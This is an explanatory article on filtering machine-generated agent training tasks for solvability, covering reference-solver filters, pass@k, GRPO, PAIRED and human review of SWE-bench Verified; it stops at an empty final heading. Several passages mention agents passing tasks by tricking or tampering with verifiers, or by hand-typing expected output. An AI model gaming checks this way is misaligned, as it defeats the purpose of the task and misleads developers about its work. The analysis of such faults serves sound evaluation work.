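# Filtering generated agent tasks for solvability with reference solvers and human reviewers

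## What a generated agent task is, and why some cannot be solved

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command or calls a tool and reads the result, until it declares the job finished or runs out of turns. Developers train and test agents on tasks, and training needs thousands of them. Paying people to write that many would cost too much, so language models and automated pipelines now produce a large share, either from scratch or from the history of software projects. Many of these generated tasks cannot be solved as written, and even SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark drawn from real GitHub issues, contained flawed tasks. Solvability filtering means discarding a task unless there is some evidence that an agent could complete it.

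### The parts of a task

*Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that generates such tasks for the Linux command line, such as sorting files or searching logs. A language model first writes an instruction, phrased as a user's request, and a private sheet of exact file contents, paths and expected results that the agent never sees. The model then writes the recipe for a container, a sealed and disposable computer system where the agent will work, and gets up to three rounds to make the container pass its initial checks. Next, it uses the private sheet to write the final tests, and the pipeline confirms that these tests fail before any work is done. Finally, OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model from 2025, attempts every task 16 times, and the pipeline drops any task that o3 never solves. This filter removed about half of all candidates and left 3,255.

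A generated agent task has an instruction, an environment (the container and its files), a set of tools, and a verifier, the program that checks whether an attempt succeeded. Customer-service tasks often also have a simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer.

A single missing detail can create a mismatch between a task's parts, as this invented example shows. The instruction is: "Summarise the errors in app.log as a table, with one row for each type of error and a count." The environment is a container that holds the log, and the only tool is a command line. The verifier is a hidden test that opens a file called /home/user/summary.csv and compares its rows with the correct counts. The instruction doesn't mention that path. An agent can count every error correctly, save the table as errors.csv, and fail. Further attempts will also fail unless the agent guesses the path.

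This fault occurs because whoever wrote the test, person or model, could see the path on the private sheet. Keeping that sheet from the agent makes the test a real check, but any detail that is on the sheet and not in the instruction becomes a secret requirement. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found that a task could ask for a script without naming a file path while the tests assumed a particular one.

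### How each part can make a task impossible

The simplest fault is missing information, as in the log-file task. A related fault is a test that is stricter than the instruction. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, found one in a generated task about repairing a web server. The instruction required the server to listen on 127.0.0.1:8080. The agent wrote exactly that into the configuration, in the standard form, but the test rejected it because its search pattern matched only the shorter line "listen 8080". An agent could therefore pass only by departing from the instruction.

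Numerical checks go wrong in the same way. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results. According to Anthropic, a researcher then found that the grader penalised an answer of 96.12 where the stored value was 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance and could not be reproduced exactly. After repairs to these faults and a switch to a less restrictive agent program, the model scored 95%. The faults alone may not explain the whole gap, since the agent program also changed, but anyone who saw only the first score would have badly underestimated the model.

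Some tasks cannot be solved, however skilled the agent, because the environment lacks files the agent needs. In another task that Yao and colleagues examined, the agent had to build a security check and match it against a reference program. Neither the container recipe nor the setup script ever created the reference program, and the folder that was supposed to hold the source code for the agent to inspect was empty. Tools can also cause trouble, but then it is harder to tell whether the task or the agent is at fault. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide for people who write such tasks, mentions a model that tended to open files in the text editor nano and then could not operate it.

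A simulated user can also make a task impossible, because it holds facts that the agent needs. If the log-file task came with a simulated colleague who knew the right path but never gave it, even when asked, the task would still be impossible. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, had annotators read conversations between agents and simulated customers and mark the customer errors that prevented completion. They found such errors in 13 of 100 airline conversations, 6 of 50 retail ones and 3 of 50 about telephone service. In one retail case, the simulated customer confirmed a change to an order and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the change. In an airline case, the customer's script called for a transfer to a human if the outbound flight was unavailable, but the simulator went on booking. Newer simulators seem better. *τ-Knowledge* (2026),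 a later benchmark in the same family, reports errors this serious in 4 of 194 conversations. Unlike a missing file, these faults can vary from run to run because the simulator is itself a language model, so the same task may be solvable in one attempt and impossible in another.

Verifiers can also be too lax. One generated task required a script that builds a report from configuration files, but the tests only looked for certain lines in the finished report and never ran the script, so an agent could pass by typing those lines in by hand. Such a task is solvable, but passing it proves little. Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read the instruction, container recipe and tests of every task in a large generated collection called TMax, and it flagged 40.4% as having verifiers too weak to check the work. In a smaller comparison, it flagged 19.6% of tasks in a collection called TermiGen for the opposite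 problem, because the tests contradicted the instruction or went beyond it. The model made these judgements without running anything. When a second model re-judged 120 of the TMax tasks blind, it agreed on 94 of the 105 that GPT-5.4 had called defective but on only 6 of the 15 it had called clean, which suggests that the true share of faulty tasks is, if anything, higher.

### Pass rates and the three kinds of unsolved task

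An attempt is one complete run of an agent on a task, up to the verifier's decision. The pass rate is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. Language models choose their output partly at random, so the same agent may pass once and fail the next time, and developers therefore run several attempts and ask whether any of them succeeded. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

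pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The true p is unknown, and it is tempting to put the observed pass rate in its place. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, shows that this shortcut gives answers that are too low on average. Its own method is to run n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and compute

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

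where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn from the n without replacement, are all failures. With 2 successes in 16 attempts, the estimate of pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or about 0.77, where the shortcut would give 0.66. With no successes at all, both methods return zero for every k. A measured pass@16 of zero therefore means that 16 attempts failed, and nothing stronger than that.

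An unsolved task, one on which every attempt so far has failed, may be broken, like the log-file task. It may instead be sound but rarely solved, meaning that a correct solution exists and the verifier would accept it, but this solver finds it perhaps once in two hundred tries. A batch of 16 attempts will then usually contain no success. Or the task may be sound but beyond this solver, whose chance of success is practically zero, even though a better model or a patient engineer would solve it. Whether a task is broken depends only on the task, but whether a sound task is rarely solved or out of reach also depends on the solver, and can change with a new model, a longer time limit or a better tool.

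The best available count comes from *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026), which examined the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark whose contributors submit tasks meant to defeat current agents. Of 639 tasks with scores, 125 had no honest pass. The researchers checked each of these against the record in a fixed order. In 14, the task author's own solution failed the tests. In 8 more, crashes and other infrastructure failures made up at least half of the failed attempts. Another 4 were passable only by tricking the verifier. For 21, the record was inconclusive. For the remaining 78, the task author's solution had passed, no fault had been found, and every agent had failed.

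Two of the tasks have the same pass rate, 0%, but their attempts failed in very different ways. On iron-codex, agents failed 33 times, and the median failed attempt contained about 275,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models write) of apparently serious work. On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 attempts failed because of infrastructure problems before any real work began.

At least 26 of the 125 tasks, about a fifth, had a demonstrable fault, and the total would be 47 if every undecided task were also faulty. The remaining 78 tasks appear sound, but for 53 of them the only evidence is a single run of the author's solution. Anthropic is more pessimistic about tasks that are never solved, and holds that when a frontier model fails all 100 attempts, the task is most often broken. The two positions are compatible because Terminal-Bench contributors try to write tasks that agents fail, and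 each supplies a solution, whereas there is less reason for an automated pipeline generating thousands of routine tasks to produce hard ones and more opportunity for it to produce broken ones.

Agents also sometimes pass broken tasks, for example by guessing a file name that the instructions omit. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found a mean pass rate of 0.17 among submissions that Terminal-Bench rejected for ambiguous or incomplete instructions.

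Mathematics problems have no container to break, so they show clearly how much the solver matters. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 64 attempts at each of 2,000 competition problems. It failed every attempt on 147 of them, but a far stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 136 of those. The small model could also solve some of the 147 itself. In fresh sets of eight attempts, it solved 2.2% of them on average, or about three problems. Agent tasks have more parts that can fail, so the share of unsolved tasks that are sound is probably lower.

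### Why an unsolved task teaches nothing

For a benchmark, an unsolved task may be the most interesting item on the list. For training it is dead weight. In verifiable-reward training a model attempts a task, the verifier returns a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the successful behaviour more likely. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came out of the DeepSeekMath project in 2024. It runs a group of attempts on the same task and judges each against the rest. The advantage of attempt i, which sets how strongly the algorithm encourages or discourages what the model did in that attempt, is

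A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, which is why implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator. All eight advantages are then 0, and the model does not change. The same happens if all eight pass, because the formula depends only on differences within the group. Other algorithms compute the advantage differently, but none can reinforce success when every attempt fails.

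Training on other tasks may eventually enable a model to solve one it previously couldn't, but often it doesn't. After 1,200 steps of ordinary GRPO on the full set of 2,000 problems, more than three quarters of Zhu and Han's 147 problems still had no successes in eight attempts.

The formula also causes a problem when attempts occasionally pass a broken task. A single pass among eight attempts gets an advantage of about +2.65, more than either pass gets when there are two. If the task is sound, this is what a developer wants, because it strongly reinforces a rare success. But if the pass came from a lucky guess at a file name, or from tampering with the test, the guess or tampering is reinforced just as strongly.

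### Why generators drift towards impossible tasks

Developers want tasks near the limit of what the solver can do, since it learns nothing from trivial or hopeless ones. One way to get them is to train the task generator too, and to reward it when the solver fails. Suppose the reward is 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the solver's observed pass rate on a new task. A task that the solver never passes then earns the highest reward. Impossible tasks are also easier to write than hard but fair ones, because the generator only has to leave out a path the solver needs or require a file that does not exist. Training therefore pushes the generator towards writing impossible tasks.

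*More* (2026), a method in which a proposer writes small programming problems for a solver, prevents this with a cut-off. The solver makes eight attempts at each problem. If at least one succeeds, the proposer's reward is 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the fraction of attempts that succeed; if none does, the reward is zero. The highest possible reward is thus 7/8, for a problem solved exactly once. The proposer gains nothing from impossible problems, but a faulty problem that one attempt passes by luck would still receive the highest reward. *More* also checks that each problem runs and gives the same result every time, which catches some of these faults. *GenEnv* (2025) rewards its generator for keeping the agent's success rate close to a chosen target, so problems that are too hard or too easy receive less reward.

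Simulated users can cause the same drift, since no agent can succeed with a customer who never gives a required account number. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a search for the conversational tactics that give an agent the most trouble. The search keeps the customer's hidden goal fixed and allows only valid conversations.

All these safeguards depend on telling a hard task from an impossible one, but the solver's failures look the same in both cases. The guide for task writers recommends reading the logs and asking, "did they fail because it's hard, or did they fail because it's unfair?" Developers have to answer that for thousands of tasks at a time, and they have not agreed on whose success, if anyone's, should count as proof that a task is solvable. Some keep only the tasks that a strong model can solve. Others rely on human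 reviewers, on a stored solution that passes the tests, or on the learner's own occasional successes. A few prefer to keep unsolved tasks so that they don't lose the sound ones among them.

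## The case for discarding tasks that a strong model cannot solve

The simplest way to find out whether a generated task is solvable is to have a strong model try it. A pipeline runs the model k times on the task and keeps the task if the verifier accepts at least one attempt. If r_1 to r_k are the rewards, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the rule is to keep the task when

max(r_1, …, r_k) = 1

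The model that makes these attempts is called the reference solver. It is often stronger than the learner, the model that will later train on the tasks, though some developers use the learner itself as the solver.

Much of the appeal is practical. The pipeline already produces the instruction, container and verifier that a model needs to attempt each task, so nobody has to read the task, write a solution or judge whether a test is fair. A developer who wants ten times as many tasks needs more computing power but no more reviewers, and can run the filter again when a better model comes out.

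A strong model's attempt tests the same setup that the learner will use in training. The model starts from the instruction alone, uses the same tools in the same container, and is graded by the same verifier. If it succeeds without cheating, all these parts worked together at least once. A second model can check for cheating by reading the successful attempts.

### Why running a stored solution is not enough

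Many pipelines store a reference solution with each task, a script that should pass the verifier. Running that script takes much less compute than running an agent 16 times, so the case for live attempts depends on what the script misses.

In the log-file task, the hidden test looks for summary.csv, but the instruction never mentions that filename. Whoever wrote the reference solution could see the private sheet, so the script saves its table as summary.csv and passes. The task looks sound, yet an agent that reads only the instruction will probably fail. A script also follows only one route, so it may never need a tool that is missing from the container or try a correct alternative that the verifier wrongly rejects. An agent may do either.

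Generated verifiers reject correct solutions often enough to matter. *CLI-Universe* (2026), a pipeline for command-line tasks, used its own method to write new tests for the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. The benchmark's official solutions passed the new tests on 91% of the sampled tasks, so the tests rejected an accepted solution on the other 9%.

In *Meta-Task* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2026), a model often failed tasks for which it had already written a solution. An agent writes each task inside a working container and has to run its own solution against its own tests before submitting the task. This produced about 15,000 tasks. Qwen3.5, the model behind the agent, then made 14,040 attempts at them and passed 5,004 times (35.6%). Pan and colleagues interpret the low pass rate as a sign that the tasks are difficult. That may be right, but faults in the tasks that the stored solution conceals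 would also lower the rate, and with about one attempt per task, the figures can't separate the two causes. The pipeline keeps successful attempts for the learner to imitate, so tasks with no successes drop out without a separate rule.

Discarding tasks that a strong model fails can be justified even if some of them are solvable, because losing a sound task (a false discard) does less harm than keeping a broken one. The learner would probably have gained little from the sound task for now, since a weaker model will rarely earn any reward on a task that a much stronger one never solves, and the generator can write another. A broken task that stays in uses up attempts in every round of training, and an occasional lucky pass reinforces whatever guess produced it. On this argument, a developer should accept many false discards to avoid a few broken tasks. The argument is weaker when the discarded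 tasks are expensive to replace, or when they are the hard ones that the developer most wanted.

### PAIRED and the second agent

Researchers used one agent's success as evidence that a task was solvable before language-model agents existed. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) studies how to generate training environments automatically, such as mazes in which an agent must find a goal. Placing walls at random rarely produced anything that looked like a maze. Rewarding a generator for making the agent fail produced mazes whose goal was walled off. Generators of language-model tasks drift towards impossible tasks in the same way.

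Their method, PAIRED, trains three models together. The protagonist is the learner, the antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same environments, and the adversary builds them. The method scores each environment by its regret:

Regret(θ) = U_θ(π_A) − U_θ(π_P)

θ is the set of settings the adversary chose, such as the positions of the walls and the goal. π_A and π_P are the current behaviour of the antagonist and the protagonist, and U_θ is the total reward an agent collects in that environment, with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to increase the regret, and the protagonist to reduce it.

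If the adversary walls off the goal, neither agent succeeds, so both rewards and the regret are zero. The adversary gains nothing from such a maze, or from one that both agents solve equally well. To score above zero, it has to build a maze that the antagonist solves better than the protagonist, which means the maze must have a solution.

In practice both agents make several runs, and PAIRED estimates the regret as the antagonist's best result minus the protagonist's average:

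Regret(θ) ≈ max U_θ(antagonist's runs) − mean U_θ(protagonist's runs)

Suppose each agent makes four runs and reaches the goal once, and reaching the goal earns 1. The estimate is then 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The first term serves the same purpose as the solvability filter, because one success in several runs shows that the environment is feasible. The second term measures how much the protagonist still has to learn, which the plain filter ignores.

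Regret also makes the mazes harder as the protagonist improves, if the reward includes a bonus for speed. The antagonist then earns more in an easier maze, so the adversary earns the most from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes they had never seen. PAIRED's agents solved Labyrinth in 40% of trials and Maze in 18%. Agents trained against an adversary rewarded only for their failure solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither. In a second experiment, the adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. An adversary trained without an antagonist drove the robot's reward to zero once the experimenters removed the limits on those forces, whereas PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible.

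Training three models against one another is hard to get right, however. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) had to add several fixes, including bonuses for varied behaviour, before PAIRED matched methods that store and replay useful environments. Most solvability filters for language-model tasks avoid this difficulty because they use a fixed solver and train nothing against it. But PAIRED's antagonist learns alongside the protagonist, so the tasks it can solve are usually not far beyond the protagonist's reach. A fixed frontier model may solve tasks that are much too hard for the model being trained. A maze simulator can also check directly whether the agent has reached the goal, whereas a model writes the verifier for a generated task and may get it wrong.

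### Endless Terminals, stage by stage

Endless Terminals, a command-line pipeline by Gandhi and colleagues, clearly illustrates the filter because it uses no human review and relies mainly on its last stage to establish that tasks are solvable.

In the first stage, the pipeline randomly picks each task's category (such as log analysis or database queries), complexity and scenario, which keeps the instructions varied. The second stage checks that the container starts with the necessary files, folders and running processes, and returns any error output to the model for correction, for up to three rounds. The third stage checks that the completion tests fail in the untouched container, because tests that passed there would reward an agent for doing nothing.

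These stages catch many faults, but they compare parts that a model wrote while it could see the private sheet, and none of them checks whether the instruction is enough by itself. The log-file task would pass all three. Its container builds, the starting tests find app.log, and the completion test fails as it should because no summary exists yet. Only the fourth stage, in which o3 attempts the task 16 times without the sheet, could expose the missing path.

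Of the 3,255 tasks that survived, o3 solved roughly half in all 16 attempts. This means that o3 never solved about half of all the candidates it attempted, always solved about a quarter, and sometimes solved the remaining quarter. If all the candidates were sound and their difficulty varied smoothly, one would expect o3 to solve more of them sometimes and fewer of them never. The pattern is therefore consistent with many of the discarded tasks being broken, though a large group of sound tasks too hard for o3 would produce the same pattern. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter also removes sound tasks that o3 cannot solve, which limits how difficult the remaining tasks can be.

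They then trained three small models on the tasks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and gave no credit for partial progress. The table gives each model's pass rate before and after training, first on held-out tasks from the same pipeline and then on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks people selected and checked.

| Model | Pipeline's own development set | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
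|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, already fine-tuned on terminal tasks | 42.6% → 59.0% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

The large gains on the development set show that a small model can learn a great deal from tasks that passed the filter, including the many that were easy for o3. The gains on Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks, are much smaller, at about two more solved tasks for the first model, one for the second and five for the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.8% on the same benchmark, with a more elaborate agent program and a higher limit on turns. On a third set of tasks, which includes general software engineering, the strongest of the three models improved only from 9.7% to 10.2%.

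It is unclear how much the filter contributed to these results. Gandhi and colleagues compare their trained models with the untrained versions and with models trained on other data, but not with models trained on the full set of candidate tasks. The results therefore show only that a pipeline with this filter produces usable tasks.

### Using the learner as the solver, with more attempts

A developer training a frontier model may have no stronger model to use as a reference solver. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a pipeline that uses the model being trained as its own reference solver and gives it more attempts to compensate.

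An agent first receives a category, such as planning a trip, and fills a database with information from the internet. It then writes tools for querying the database and proposes a simple task, with code for a solution and a verifier. The solution may call the tools and do calculations, but it may not read the database directly, so it works under the same restriction as the learner. If the solution's output fails the verifier, the agent revises the solution or the verifier until the output passes. The agent then makes the task harder in steps, updating the solution and verifier each time and adding tools when the existing ones aren't enough. In one finished task, the user wants a three-day itinerary that never repeats a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant, with limits on food and ticket prices that depend on the cost of the second night's hotel. Such an itinerary takes a long search to find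 but is easy to check.

Every task in this collection therefore arrived with a solution that had passed its verifier. DeepSeek nonetheless ran reinforcement learning on the tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2 and kept only those with a non-zero pass@100, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. The large number of attempts matters for rarely solved tasks. A task that the solver completes once in a hundred tries on average has a 15% chance of passing a filter with 16 attempts and a 63% chance with 100.

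The remaining tasks were not easy. On a random sample of 50 synthesised tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the model that had helped to write them, succeeded in 12% of single attempts, and its pass@4 was 26%. GPT-5-Thinking, the best of the three outside models that DeepSeek tested, reached 62% and 82%. Training on these tasks alone improved an early version of DeepSeek-V3.2 on τ²-Bench and two other tests of tool use, while training only on search and coding tasks did not. This is better evidence of transfer than the Terminal-Bench results of Endless Terminals, but both results reflect the whole collection of tasks and do not isolate the effect of the filter.

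### Search questions

The same rule works for questions that an agent must answer by searching the web. *REDSearcher* (2026) builds such questions from networks of linked facts and runs five checks on each one. The checks that need little compute come first, so that the compute-heavy agent runs are used only on questions that have passed the other checks.

A language model without tools first tries the question, and the pipeline drops it if the model answers correctly. The pipeline then enters the question into a search engine and drops it if the stored answer appears nowhere in the summaries of the top 50 results. Next, a model rejects the question if it clearly contradicts the evidence behind it. A strong search agent then makes n independent attempts, and the pipeline keeps the question if at least one gives the stored answer. It also records the pass rate as a measure of confidence. Lastly,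 it checks the successful attempts for other plausible answers and removes questions that seem to have more than one answer.

A match with the stored answer is stronger evidence here than in many terminal tasks, because an agent is unlikely to produce a specific name or title by accident. The rule also discards questions whose stored answer is wrong, because an agent that finds the true answer fails every time.

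University-level annotators examined 500 of the questions and judged that more than 85% were consistent and had enough supporting evidence. Annotators given half an hour per question solved 47%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved about 40%. Discarding every question the annotators could not solve in that time would have removed more than half of a mostly well-formed set. This result favours a machine solver with several attempts over a person with one, at least for long searches. Up to 15% of the questions also had faults that the automatic checks apparently missed.

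### Solvers with hints

Some pipelines help the reference solver so that it can confirm that harder tasks are solvable. *CLI-Universe* has one agent attempt each task with an internal hint about the solution and a separate agent attempt it without the hint. It keeps the task only if the first agent succeeds and the second fails. This removes tasks that are too easy and tasks that neither agent completed, and the hinted success also gives the learner an example to imitate.

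*Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), which generates tasks that move between several interfaces, also runs attempts with and without hints. In one task, the agent has to confirm a go-ahead in a messaging service, then write a script that combines three local sources, ranks the candidates and saves a shortlist. One of three attempts with hints succeeded and all three without hints failed, so the pipeline classified the task as hard. Each accepted task was solved by at least one agent but not by all of them, and the mean success rate was 21.3%.

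Hints let the filter keep harder tasks, but a hinted success doesn't show that the instruction alone contains enough information, as an unaided success does. If the hint for the log-file task mentioned summary.csv, the solver would pass with the hint and fail without it, and the filter would keep a broken task as if it were a hard one. Hints that give advice about method are fairly safe, but a hint that reveals a detail from the private sheet makes the attempt useless as a test of the instruction.

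### Tasks with users

For tasks that involve a user's request, *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) generates a database, a set of tools and a request for each domain, along with the correct sequence of tool calls and a piece of information that the agent must mention during the task. It discards a task if the correct calls produce an error, if language models fail all eight attempts at it, or if an agent can pass without doing anything. An attempt succeeds only if it leaves the database in the right state, works on the right entries and mentions the required information.

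When attempts involve a live simulated customer, a failure may be the customer's fault. *EnvFactory* (2026) runs k attempts at each request, with agents and simulated users working together in a sandbox, and selects the attempt that best resolves the request. It then removes unnecessary tool calls and questions and uses the result as the reference solution. During training, *AutoForge* (2025) uses a judge model to check the conversation against the customer's intended request for false information, statements that go beyond the request, and failures to answer the agent's questions. It then masks out the customer errors that the judge finds. A solvability filter could use the same check to set aside attempts affected by customer errors and run replacements.

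This filter can tolerate occasional mistakes by the customer because a task needs only one success to pass. If customer errors occurred independently at the 13% rate of τ²-Bench's airline conversations, the chance that they would spoil all eight attempts at a task would be less than one in ten million. If the customer's script omits an account number that the agent needs, all eight attempts will fail, and the filter will correctly discard the task.

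## The case for letting people decide which tasks are fair

When o3 fails the log-file task 16 times, the pipeline records the failures but not their cause. A person who reads the instruction next to the hidden test can spot the missing file name in a minute. Some developers conclude that only a person can tell an unfair task from a hard one, so they have reviewers decide which tasks to keep.

The argument for human review depends on what "unfair" means. A test may check details that the instruction leaves out and still be fair, because engineers fill in some details from convention. If an instruction asks for an error on invalid input, the test can reasonably require the language's standard error type, but not an exact error message. Many cases fall between these two, and settling them takes a sense of what a competent person would assume, which running the tests doesn't provide.

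A reviewer can also keep a task that no current model solves, so the best available solver does not limit how hard tasks can be. A reviewer who notices that the instruction omits a path can add it, while a solver filter can only discard the task.

### Judging a task and attempting it

A human reviewer can either judge a task or attempt it. A judge reads the instruction, the tests and usually the reference solution, then says whether they think a capable person could have passed. A reviewer who attempts the task gets only what the agent gets.

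Judging whether a task is fair is quicker than attempting it and produces an explanation, but the judge has usually seen the answer and has to guess what somebody without it would do. A person's successful attempt is the same kind of evidence as a model's, and a failed attempt is just as ambiguous, because the person may have lacked the skill, patience or time.

### How OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified

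The best-known human filter for agent tasks used judges. SWE-bench takes each task from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the project's code and the issue's text. The tests that grade its work come from the pull request, the code change that originally fixed the issue. Some of these tests fail before the fix and must pass after it, and others check that nothing else has broken. The projects' programmers wrote all these tests to confirm their own fix and didn't intend them for grading other people's fixes.

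OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers with Python experience screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks themselves and used them to test applicants. Reviewers did not have to know a project beforehand, but they had time to study it.

Reviewers following OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* first opened the pull request and got to know it. They then read the issue text without the discussion below it, imagining they were an engineer who had to fix the problem and could not ask questions. They scored the issue from 0, where it is clear what a solution requires, to 3, where it is almost impossible to understand the request. Next they studied the original fix and its tests, and scored from 0 to 3 whether the tests would accept every reasonable solution. They had to explain each score in writing. They also estimated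 how long an experienced engineer would take, and could report any other major problem. They did not have to write a solution. The scored questions were mostly about tests that reject good work, so reviewers who noticed a test that accepted bad work had to report it as another problem.

One task from the scikit-learn project shows what reviewers were looking for. A user had noticed that a setting called "copy" had no effect, and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test required the code to show a deprecation warning, with exact wording, whenever anyone used the setting. The maintainers had settled on that wording in a discussion the agent never sees. An agent could sensibly read the issue as a request to make the setting work, do so, and fail. By contrast, reviewers approved a task from the sympy project in which the issue quoted an expression that crashed the program and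 the test checked that same expression.

Three reviewers scored each task separately, and OpenAI removed the task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either question. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issue text and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Many tasks had both faults, and the filter removed 68.3% in all. OpenAI chose 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, including as many of the longer ones as possible.

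The best score of GPT-4o, then a leading model, rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the filtered one. The rise alone does not show that reviewers had removed impossible tasks, because removing hard ones would also raise the score. Filtering did reduce the share of long tasks: reviewers estimated that 22% of the original sample would take an engineer more than an hour, compared with 9% of the filtered set.

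OpenAI therefore compared scores within each band of estimated difficulty. If reviewers had only removed hard tasks, agents' scores within each band should have stayed about the same. Instead, average scores rose within bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which held most of the tasks. This is good evidence that reviewers removed impossible tasks, although the bands are rough. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, mention a small trial in which the evaluation group METR had engineers fix six of the tasks. Reviewers had estimated that four of these would take under 15 minutes, but the engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Scores within a band could therefore also have risen because reviewers removed its harder tasks.

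### The effect of letting one reviewer veto a task

Letting any one reviewer reject a task catches more faults, but it also discards more sound tasks. If each of n reviewers wrongly flags a share f of the sound tasks, and their mistakes are independent, then

share of sound tasks lost = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If three reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of sound tasks, the filter loses 27% of those tasks. OpenAI accepted this kind of loss and described its own process as probably "overzealous". The table compares the veto with two milder rules, also assuming that each reviewer misses 30% of broken tasks.

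| The filter discards a task if | Sound tasks lost | Broken tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| any reviewer objects | 27.1% | 2.7% |
| at least two object | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| all three object | 0.1% | 65.7% |

OpenAI needed only 500 tasks and had 1,699 candidates, so it could accept the losses in the first row. A developer with few candidates might prefer the second row.

In practice, reviewers disagree a good deal. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) measured the agreement among OpenAI's reviewers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.67, but the reviewers reached a little over 0.2 on the clarity of the issue and 0.41 on the tests. To try to improve on this, seven software engineering researchers applied the same scales to 840 tasks from another collection, with two people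 rating each task, and met every week to discuss their disagreements. They spent about 880 hours on the work, but their agreement did not pass 0.67 in any week. Agreement on the tests was highest in a week spent largely on a project they had already discussed in depth, and lowest on a project whose subject they did not know well.

Agreement this low suggests that not every competent person can tell whether a task is fair, so whether a borderline task is kept depends heavily on which three people review it.

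### What later reviewers found in the filtered set

The first outside estimate of SWE-bench Verified's error rate was reassuringly low. In June 2025, Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, examined by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading submissions had solved, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an error rate of 6% for the whole benchmark, and also applying it to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved gave 10%.

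OpenAI's own audit, reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), was less favourable. It covered 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, about 82.

Most of these faults were of the kind the 2024 reviewers had looked for. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One task from the pylint project, for example, was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the test file imported a function called get_annotation that was not named in the issue. A solution without a function of that name failed before any test could run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. One pull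 request in sympy had fixed three issues with the same function. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three, so models often made the requested fix correctly and still failed. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them. Models tend to have trouble with tasks that reject correct work, so this choice concentrated the broken tasks. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the full benchmark would be 82/500, or about 16%. The true rate is probably higher, because models can also pass faulty tasks. A task with a lax test can be easy to pass, and a model that saw the original fix in training may pass a test that is impossible to satisfy fairly, as GPT-5.2 apparently did on some of the 31 near-impossible tasks it solved.

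Even 16% is far more than the veto rule should have let through. If half of all candidates were broken and reviewers had the error rates in the table, less than 4% of the surviving tasks would be broken. Either the 2024 reviewers each missed far more than 30% of the faults, or they tended to miss the same ones. The second explanation is plausible because the form directed all of them to the original fix first. Someone who has just read a solution containing get_annotation may not notice that nobody else would choose that name.

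Part of the gap may also come from a change of standard. Brand and Denain, who say they judged strictly, found faults in 35% of a sample of very hard tasks. OpenAI's engineers found faults in 59.4% of a set that was chosen in a similar way but included tasks o3 sometimes solved. If both teams had applied the same standard, one would expect OpenAI's rate to be the lower of the two.

### Two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro

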